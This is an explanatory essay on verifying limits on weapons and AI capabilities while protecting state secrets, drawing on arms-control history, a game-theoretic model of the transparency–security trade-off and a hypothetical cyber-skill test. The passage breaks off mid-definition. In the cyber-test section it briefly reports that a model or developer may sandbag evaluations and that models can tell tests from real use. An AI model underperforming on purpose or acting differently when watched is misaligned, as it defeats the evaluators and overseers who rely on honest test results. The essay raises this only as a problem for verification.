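# Verifying limits on what weapons and AI systems can do while protecting state secrets

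## What is a capability limit, and which secrets does checking it expose?

Arms control is the practice of restricting which weapons states may build, keep or use, usually by agreement between them. The United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate limits on their nuclear forces in the late 1960s, and most of the agreements they signed over the next decades limited the number of launchers or warheads. A few agreements restricted how well a weapon could perform. In the 2020s, researchers began to ask whether rival states could make similar agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). Counting is less useful for AI, because software costs almost nothing to copy and even one copy of a program that can hack into power stations is a problem. Agreements about AI would therefore have to consider performance from the start. But checking a limit on performance requires learning how good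 a rival's technology is, which states hide from each other.

### Counting and measuring

*Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook of arms control terms (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), refers to "quantitative or qualitative restrictions" on military equipment. A quantitative limit caps how many of a defined item a party may have, while a qualitative limit, or capability limit, caps how well the item performs.

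Missiles have been subject to both kinds of limit. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 until 5 February 2026, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with 1,550 warheads among them, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*. The encyclopedia entry *New START* notes that the counting rules treated each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so the real total could exceed the cap by a few hundred. In 1991, the United Nations Security Council set the other kind of limit when it called for the elimination of Iraq's ballistic missiles with a range of over 150 kilometres. This limit applied to each missile regardless of how many Iraq had, so even one with a range of 160 kilometres would have broken it.

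For AI, a quantitative limit could cap the number of specialised chips that a state runs in its data centres. A qualitative limit might require developers to stop training a large model once its skill at attacking computer systems reaches a certain level on an objective, standard test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this example without endorsing it.

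Many limits combine a count with a performance threshold. The missiles that New START counted included intercontinental ballistic missiles, which are defined by their range. The glossary of the 1991 START treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the threshold as 5,500 kilometres for land-based missiles. New START kept that figure, which India Strategic explains as the shortest distance between Russian territory and the continental United States, excluding Alaska. A land-based missile that could fly only 5,400 kilometres did not count. The two sides therefore had to agree which types of missile met the threshold before anyone could count them.

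### Who collects the evidence and who judges it

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Monitoring collects data about the other side's forces and activities. Verification is the whole process by which a government uses those data to judge compliance. In the last step, which is political, leaders decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether it matters.

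A dispute from the 1980s shows the difference. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outward. US monitoring detected such a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, but the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have made the site legal. It later admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019) recount the episode in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* and stress that the treaties between the two countries set up no independent body to rule on such disputes, so each state analysed the data and decided for itself. In agreements with many members, an international organisation often collects the data and sometimes analyses it, but Tulliu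 and Schmalberger point out that the member states still decide whether a party has failed to comply.

States gather evidence of compliance through national technical means and cooperative monitoring. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening posts. They work from outside the other side's territory, and the state would operate them with or without a treaty. Cooperative monitoring needs the other side's consent and includes data exchanges, sensors at agreed places and on-site inspections. New START allowed 18 such inspections a year.

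Satellites can find a missile silo, and probably a large data centre, which draws a lot of power and needs cooling, but they cannot detect an AI system's test score. Intelligence services may pick up hints of what a rival's AI can do once the rival uses it in its economy or armed forces. Learning anything as exact as a score will almost certainly take cooperation, which brings outsiders close to secrets.

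### What there is to test

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of today's models learn to do this from data instead of hand-written rules. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that each weight is the strength of one connection in the model's network, and that training adjusts the weights repeatedly until performance improves.

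Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A large run might take 10<sup>25</sup> of them, or ten million billion billion. (Confusingly, "compute" by itself often means the chips.)

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, with set tasks, set conditions and a rule for scoring. The score depends on the set-up as well as the model, so it is less clear-cut than the range of a missile. A model may do better at mathematics with a calculator program than without one, and a well-chosen prompt or further training can also raise its score. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation".

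AI has its own version of the mixed limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance, and open to monitoring, every training run above a specified amount of computation. Training compute here is a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the capability the parties care about. Daley defends monitoring it in the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves traces before the model is finished, but he says that it serves as a warning indicator and does not measure capability. Better algorithms let a developer get more skill from the same number of operations, and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

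### Four kinds of secret

The most obvious secret is how the object is made, which means the design of a nuclear weapon or the weights, code and training methods of an AI model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief could avoid most of that cost.

How well the object performs is a separate secret from its design. A developer might publish every performance figure and still keep the design secret, as manufacturers of ordinary goods routinely do. An enemy who knows a missile's true accuracy knows which of its own bunkers are safe. A state that learns its rival's model is poor at attacking one type of network can focus its defenses elsewhere.

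The content of the test is another secret, and it belongs to the inspecting side. A 150-kilometre limit involves no such secret, because knowing how a distance is measured doesn't help anyone cheat. But if test questions leak into a model's training data, its scores rise without a matching gain in skill, a problem known as data contamination. In an agreement that rewards low scores, a leak would instead show the tested state which tasks its model should fail. A serious test of cyber skill might also include software flaws that the testing state has found and wants to keep secret.

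Finally, an inspection can expose secrets about whatever else is at the site. According to Daley, an inspector trying to establish the size of one training run at a computing centre might also learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Anything an inspector learns beyond whether the other side is keeping the agreement is called collateral information. Chemical weapons inspectors have long faced the same problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may "manage" access to protect sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means.

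All four are examples of what scholars call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that reassures one side may weaken the other. No single remedy works for all of them, though, and it is easy to confuse hiding a design with hiding a level of performance.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead of a declared type. The answer is yes or no, and it need not reveal how the warhead works. Physicists have proposed ways to give that answer without revealing the design, including zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Now suppose the inspector wants to know whether an AI model scores below 60 on some test. A clever enough procedure might keep the model's weights hidden, but it can't hide performance completely, because the inspector learns whether the score is below 60.

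How much a verdict reveals depends on what the other side already believed. A rival learns almost nothing from a pass if it had assumed a score of 50, but it discovers a weakness if it had feared a score of 90. Repeated checks can reveal the score itself. An inspector free to choose a new threshold for each check could find any whole-number score from 0 to 100 with seven yes-or-no answers, since each answer can halve the remaining range and 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. The parties can prevent this by fixing one test and one threshold in the treaty. It would be harder to hide the timing of a laboratory's experiments, which Daley warns even a series of bare attestations may reveal. In principle, an inspection can keep a design entirely secret, but a check on performance has to reveal whether the system is within the limit.

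### Two states and a cyber test

Suppose two rival states, each with its own advanced AI models, agree that neither will hold a model that scores above 60 on a 100-task test of offensive cyber skill. The test measures how well a model can find weaknesses in other people's computer systems and use them to break in. The worry behind such a rule is real. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

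In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three conditions that one country would need to meet to test another's model: confidence that the right model is being tested, protection for both sides' sensitive information (such as the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions), and a test that measures what it should. The need to protect secrets limits how the parties can gather evidence. In the cyber case, that evidence has to establish four things.

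1. The test measures the skill. A model might do well on a hundred set exercises and badly against a defended network, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap" of this kind across the field: results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

2. The model did its best. In an ordinary examination the candidate wants a high mark. Here the state under test wants a low one, and it may know tricks of elicitation that the testers lack. Either the developer or the model itself may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can also tell a test from real use.

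3. The tested model is the one in use. Developers often alter a model between the version they give to outside testers and the version they release, usually for innocent reasons. A state with something to hide could present a weaker model and run a stronger one. To rule this out the testers have to tie the model in front of them to the one at work elsewhere, and that brings them close to the weights.

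4. No stronger model exists. A perfect test of a declared model gives no information about a model that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence services could look for signs of far more capable systems, since a state would gain a lot by deploying them in its economy or its armed forces and some of that deployment would show. But they single out two uses that might not show, AI development and cyber operations. The second is exactly what the two states have agreed to limit.

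## Why can more inspection make an agreement harder to reach?

If each state in the cyber example fears that the other is hiding a stronger model, both could let inspectors into every data centre at any hour. States have rarely done anything like this, even for weapons that are much easier to find than software. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the real obstacle is what else the other side would see. The usual explanation is that states expect each other to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole story, because a state that wants to prove its good behaviour can let the other side look. They built a mathematical model to work out when the risk of revealing other information prevents an agreement.

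### The model

Two states, A and B, dispute something they could divide, such as territory or influence. The whole is worth 1 in each period. B may try to acquire a new weapon. Each period runs as follows.

1. A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. "Conflict" here covers any costly response that protects A's position, including war, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms race. It ends the game.
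2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon. An attempt costs something and may fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once, since B wants to use its new power in bargaining, and A has to offer more from then on. If the attempt fails, A may still detect that B tried. Detection is at least as likely when B is open.

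Without a deal, B arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or fights. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman explain that B also stays closed to protect its prospects in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide its arming, since A takes that for granted.

Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B cheating, the rewards stop. In a "closed" deal, A relies on its own satellites and spies. In an "open" deal, B also admits inspectors or cooperates in some other way. With the notation slightly simplified, a closed deal is possible if and only if

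δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. If δ is 0.9, one unit in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.
- λ is the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed so far.
- k is what one attempt costs B.
- W is the value B can expect, over all future periods, once it has the new weapon.
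- P is the value B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.
- S is the surplus, meaning the total value of the dispute minus what the two sides would get between them if the deal ended.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward that B puts at risk. A can give B at most S on top of P, because A would be better off with no deal than giving more. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, which ends the deal, or if it fails and A notices. The deal holds only if detection is likely enough that B doesn't gain by cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

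If A's own satellites and spies can't detect arming reliably enough, B can allow inspections to make detection more likely. Suppose inspectors could learn only whether B was arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be available, however great the temptation to cheat, and that detection would never have to be perfect. They assume that the periods in their model are short, so B can't get far before A reacts. If A sees cheating as soon as it starts, A can respond at least as well as it could have without a deal, and until then both sides save the cost of arming.

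In practice inspectors learn other things too, such as where to aim missiles or whom to recruit as a source. This knowledge improves A's prospects in a conflict. If it improves them too much, A will prefer exploiting it to keeping the deal, and B, expecting this, will refuse access. The security requirement is that access stay below that point. When the trade-off is severe, any access that satisfies the transparency requirement violates the security requirement, so no deal is possible.

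### A worked example

Take some invented numbers. The discount factor is 0.9, so the dispute is worth 10 in total. Each attempt at arming costs B 0.1 and succeeds with a chance of 0.2. If the deal breaks down, A gets 5 and B gets 3, and conflict destroys the remaining 2, which is the surplus. A newly armed B would get 7. (The full model derives the punishment values from the other quantities. This example simply assumes 5 and 3, as if A were certain to start a conflict on catching B, so the results illustrate which way each quantity pushes and are not estimates for real states.)

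B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.62. The reward at risk is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2, or 0.36 + 1.44τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least 0.26/1.44, or about 0.18.

The figure can be this low because A can leave B with 5 of the 10 under the deal. Successful cheating would raise B from 5 to 7, getting caught would drop it to 3, and every attempt costs money. The table changes one assumption at a time.

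| Change from the starting case | Surplus | B's temptation | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| A newly armed B gets 9 instead of 7 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Each attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Inspection shifts the conflict values from 5 and 3 to 6 and 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

A more powerful weapon or a faster programme needs closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much more against a rival that has none.

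In the last row, inspectors have learned facts that would help A in a conflict. A now needs at least 6 to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward B. B also has more to gain from arming, because its position without the weapon is worse. Suppose A's own intelligence would catch an attempt with probability 0.10, and inspections raise this to 0.30. That would have been enough when the minimum was 0.18, but the same inspections have raised the minimum to 0.41, so the deal still fails.

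Better detection can solve that problem, but it can't solve a breach of the security requirement, which is

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)P] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is the value A can expect from a conflict while B is open. The term δX is what A could get by exploiting its access next period. The terms in k, W and P are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. B would be closed again by that point, so P stays at 3. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided. If the sum exceeds the total of 10, no division can keep both sides in the deal. With the numbers above, the condition becomes 4.32 + 0.9X ≤ 10, so X can be at most about 6.3. An X of 6 just meets the condition, but if the inspectors learned enough to raise it to 6.5, no deal would be possible even if they were sure to catch every violation.

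### What makes the trade-off severe

The severity of the problem depends on how much access inspectors need and how much that access reveals. Inspectors need more access when the forbidden item is small, when a state can produce it quickly or at many sites, and when it resembles something permitted. Their access reveals more when the item is near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. States produce the material slowly in a few large plants. Turning it into a bomb is a small job that a state could do on any of many military bases and disguise as testing of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit those bases. Inspections give away little in a state with a free press and civilian ownership of the relevant sites, because outsiders could already find out most of what inspectors would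 see.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reasoned this way in 1951, when it assessed a plan for American and Soviet inspectors to take a census of each other's forces. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* advised that inspectors should verify numbers, types and sizes as freely as possible but stay away from technical specifications and performance data. It wanted to keep research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons out of the census because these were the measure of American technological superiority. The CIA accepted that the United States would learn less about Soviet forces as a result. It thought a well-designed census could in theory give the United States more information than it gave the Soviet Union in the early phases, because the Soviets already knew far more about American forces than the United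 States knew about theirs. But it expected this to be extremely difficult in practice, and it saw a growing danger that the Soviets would gain more as inspections went deeper.

This advice allows quantitative limits but very few qualitative ones. Inspectors who may not measure performance can still count bombers, but they can't check a limit on how well a bomber performs, because that requires the data they are forbidden to collect. When the limit is on capability, the information A needs to verify it is part of what raises A's conflict value.

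*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and they see more in doing so if the technology is widely used.

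| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: limits that states can check with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: a deal needs intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" |

States can reach a deal on dual-use technology, as they have with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so nobody can check its purpose from outside. Most states let the International Atomic Energy Agency into such plants to check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to how little a nuclear plant reveals about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial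 secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military risk, and they saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, which made 29 episodes because some technologies moved between categories over time. Five episodes fell into the dead zone, and only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. This evidence is limited because there are only five cases and they did the classifying themselves. Cyber weapons also differ from missiles in many other ways, which could also affect whether states reach an agreement.

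Space technology is better evidence because it changed category between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s, satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. In 1967, the two powers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without inspections. By the late 1970s, both armed forces and many businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978 and soon ran into a dispute about whether the US Space Shuttle counted as such a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections could disclose too much. Worsening relations between the superpowers can't fully explain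 the failure, because the talks had already stalled when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments had signed a missile treaty that June.

An advanced AI model would probably belong in the dead zone too. A model that can find software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers, and companies and armies run such models in the same kinds of data centres. But how much inspectors learn depends partly on their equipment. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, a sensor could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design.

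### Capabilities that fail once a rival knows of them

The model doesn't specify how much a given piece of knowledge is worth to the inspecting side, and this varies enormously. Green and Long (2017) observe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that some capabilities, unlike a new tank, work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because the Soviets might respond by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the tracking ability it had lost.

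A weapon can't deter anyone while it is hidden. Green and Long (2019) suggest in *Conceal or Reveal* that governments weigh how hard a capability would be to replace against how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting the Soviet military's command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so hiding the programme was the obvious choice. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. Green and Long found that, in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal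 a capability that they might be able to duplicate and that the rival might struggle to counter.

Offensive cyber skill is more like submarine tracking than like a tank, because a test that shows which flaw a model exploits lets the other side repair it. Disclosing only the model's score reveals less. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects to Green and Long that a state can demonstrate a capability while hiding the technical details, so the choice isn't simply between concealing and revealing. This works for a state that wants to look strong. Under a capability limit, however, a state has to prove that it is *not* strong, and the result itself may be damaging. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

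### Rival explanations

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how big the races were, but researchers would have to rule out other explanations before they could estimate how much of that spending a milder trade-off would have prevented.

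Many scholars blamed domestic politics. In Washington, hawks rejected treaties because the Soviets might cheat undetected, while doves were content with less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspection carried no security risk, the two governments could have ended the argument by adopting whatever level the most suspicious faction demanded. A 1984 dispute within the American government fits their argument well, because it was about the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Agencies disagreed about whether a treaty on chemical weapons should give inspectors unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The office of the Secretary of Defense favoured this. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed it because the Soviets would get the same access to sensitive American sites that had nothing to do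 with chemical weapons.

The Soviet change of mind before the INF Treaty fits the model less well. Soviet political leaders overruled the generals after deciding that they were resisting inspection mainly to hide disorganisation and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman describe this as a state reassessing the trade-off as mild. But the secrets had hardly changed, so one could just as well describe it as politicians winning a fight with the army. The model can't distinguish between these accounts because it treats each state as a single actor. Both are probably right, since the factions were fighting over the trade-off and politics decided whose estimate of the danger counted.

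Public positions are poor evidence either way. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have found unsafe at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. Secret assessments such as the CIA's are better evidence, because they weren't written for the other side to read.

Another explanation is that states reject limits because they hope to come out ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government set on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, which a deal could provide. This is right in principle, but it assumes that the two sides agree on how a race would end, as they do in the model, where everything except B's secret investment is common knowledge. Suppose instead that A expects to get 7 out of 10 from a race and B expects to get 5. Their expectations add up to 12, so no division will satisfy both, even if inspections are harmless. This could easily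 happen with AI, where each side may believe that its next model will put it ahead. But Vaynman and Volpe note that the hope of advantage doesn't easily explain why states have failed to limit weapons that both sides considered costly or dangerous. A severe trade-off is enough to block an agreement, though states might still fail to agree without one.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, A sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never has a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but would make deals harder to sustain because A might punish a state that had complied. If each period brought a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twenty periods would be about 64%. Tests of AI models seem especially prone to false alarms, since a better prompt can raise the score of an unchanged model.

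The basic model also lets only B arm. The online appendix extends it to two states that can each arm and inspect, and the main results hold, with the added condition that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either side. Another simplification is that B is either open or closed, whereas real negotiators bargain over how many sites inspectors may visit and how much notice they must give. Coe and Vaynman argue that such bargaining wouldn't help in the worst cases, where no degree of openness works.

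The model also treats arming as all or nothing. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if states could arm by degrees, but they don't work this out, and the degrees matter a good deal for a capability limit. One missile or bomber above New START's limit of 700 deployed would have made that force about 0.14% larger. It is much harder to say how much a state gains when its AI model scores 63 on a cyber test instead of 60, and therefore how likely detection must be to deter the state from cheating.

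## Why did arms treaties mostly limit numbers?

Negotiators picked things a rival could see from outside, such as battleships or missile silos, and limited how many each side could have. Sometimes they also limited their size, since that is visible too. This way, they mostly avoided judging small differences in performance.

### Ships, aircraft and armies

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. No new battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The London treaty of 1930 extended similar limits to smaller warships.

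Neither treaty provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman found that the governments relied on spies and newspapers to learn of new ones. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

Tonnage was harder to check, because spies could spot an oversized ship only if it was far over the limit. In August 1936, a fuel explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, in service since 1931, and it put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. Once the ship was in dry dock, the British could examine the hull, and they found that it was more than a tenth over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. The Admiralty had already accepted that it would miss small excesses, which it considered marginal.

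The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reservists, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that this had worked. But Britain feared that if inspectors exposed its low stocks, France would stop believing the British promise to defend it against a German attack. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

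Another approach, "qualitative disarmament", became popular at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932. It meant abolishing the weapons most useful to an attacker and keeping those most useful to a defender. (A "qualitative limit" in the sense used here caps how well weapons perform rather than banning whole types.) The conference asked committees of experts to say which weapons were offensive. British and American naval experts called submarines offensive but not battleships, while countries with weaker fleets tended to think the reverse. Anyone can measure a gun's calibre, but whether the gun is "offensive" depends on what its owner plans to do with it. Germany walked out in 1933, and the conference never produced a treaty.

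The naval limits lasted until the mid-1930s. They did reduce spending on large warships, although the great powers went on arming in other ways.

### Why the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded

In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. That June, the Committee of Principals, a group of senior American officials, met to approve a paper on how to verify the freeze. Its *Summary of Actions* lists four unresolved issues: how to control launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype testing, what counted as a missile defence, and whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance as well. The officials also discussed the risk of compromising intelligence sources.

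Even this plan, which relied on inspectors, left out much of what makes a missile effective. After the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented the Chiefs' views, the committee agreed not to add guidance systems or re-entry vehicles to the list of controlled parts. Guidance largely determines a missile's accuracy, and the re-entry vehicle carries the warhead to its target.

The Soviet Union had long regarded inspection before complete disarmament as an excuse for espionage. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, traces how the United States gradually stopped asking for inspection. In 1965, some American specialists already argued that the United States could verify a limit on launchers by itself. By July 1968 the government was privately willing to accept an agreement without close inspection, and in 1970 the Soviets ruled out inspection altogether. Coe and Vaynman think satellites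 explain why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced two agreements in 1972, succeeded where the freeze had failed.

Satellites were probably only part of the reason. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it was ahead in land-based missiles. In its letter submitting the agreements to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) counted 1,054 American launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and estimated 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. One of the agreements, the Interim Agreement, banned new construction of such launchers for five years and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

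The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could find them. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads were on the missile inside. This mattered because both countries were developing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which can send each warhead to a different target. The State Department noted that the agreement allowed the United States to convert existing launchers for two such missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon. The United States eventually had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. Putting them into silos that had held single-warhead missiles added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher.

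According to Perry, a missile's outside dimensions also reveal little about its accuracy or how well it and its silo would survive an attack.

The Interim Agreement's one rule about size was that neither side could enlarge the dimensions of a silo by more than 10–15% when modernising it. The United States also wanted to restrict the size of the missiles, so it announced what it would regard as a "heavy" missile, but the Soviets never accepted this definition and went ahead with a programme of larger missiles. When a senator called the changes a clear violation, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that they violated "our interpretation of our unilateral statement", and he wasn't sure that this bound the Soviets.

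### How SALT II turned capabilities into things to count

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), usually called SALT II, in Vienna. The Senate never approved it, but each government said it would observe it as long as the other did. The treaty allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. Up to 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

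To check the smaller number, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs and which of its bombers carried cruise missiles. Satellites couldn't show this directly, so the negotiators wrote rules that let each side work it out from things it could see.

If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) quotes the slogan "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed". Nobody can count the warheads on a missile in its silo without inspecting it, but the other side can watch a test flight, in which the missile releases its warheads one after another.

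Once a launcher had contained or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of that type counted towards the limit, apart from those used for tests and training. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, launchers for single-warhead missiles looked like launchers for missiles with MIRVs, so the treaty counted every intercontinental missile launcher in both areas as if it held a missile with MIRVs. If either side later built or substantially altered launchers, those for missiles with MIRVs had to look different from outside than those for single-warhead missiles.

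**Aircraft.** The same type of aircraft can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job, such as the absence of bomb-bay doors. The Soviet Union agreed to give such features to 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers.

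The rule was looser for existing bombers that didn't carry long-range cruise missiles. They only had to look different from those that did, and the difference didn't have to be related to carrying missiles. The United States later added curved fairings where the wings joined the body on B-52s that carried cruise missiles, to make them recognizable by satellite.

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile that apparently shared several components with the shorter-range SS-20, which didn't count towards the limits. The Federation of American Scientists says the United States wanted the ban because it would have been very difficult to tell the two missiles apart once the Soviets had deployed both.

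These rules dealt with what a weapon could carry, regardless of what it actually carried. This worked reasonably well while the parties were counting launchers, but it would have worked much less well for the limit of 5,000 missile warheads per side that President Reagan proposed in 1982. Lowenthal calculated the effect of counting every missile as carrying the largest number of warheads used in its tests.

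| Missile | Number of missiles | Warheads actually carried | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The two types of American missile carried fewer than 5,000 warheads between them but would have counted as carrying 8,330. The United States would have had to scrap many missiles to get under the limit. It would also have had a reason to put the maximum number of warheads on those it kept, since they would count as full anyway. Lowenthal also worried that fewer launchers would mean fewer targets, which might make a surprise attack look more likely to succeed.

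The two sides argued for years about whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber. Its range depended on whether other aircraft refuelled it in the air, and Perry points out that a conversion kit could turn almost any large aircraft into a tanker. The Backfire stayed outside the limits, but the Soviets promised separately not to give it intercontinental range and not to build more than 30 a year.

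### Radar power multiplied by antenna area

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences. It allowed each side 100 interceptor missiles at each of two sites. It also restricted radars, because a country with enough large radars could later add interceptors and defend its whole territory. The Department of Defense's 1971 paper *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes* records the view of the Defense Secretary's office that radars were "the fundamental element" in controlling any expansion of missile defences, legal or secret.

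But many radars can track a missile, including some that countries build for air defence or air traffic control. The treaty needed a way to separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the negotiators chose a physical quantity that they called "potential". In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they defined it as

potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres)

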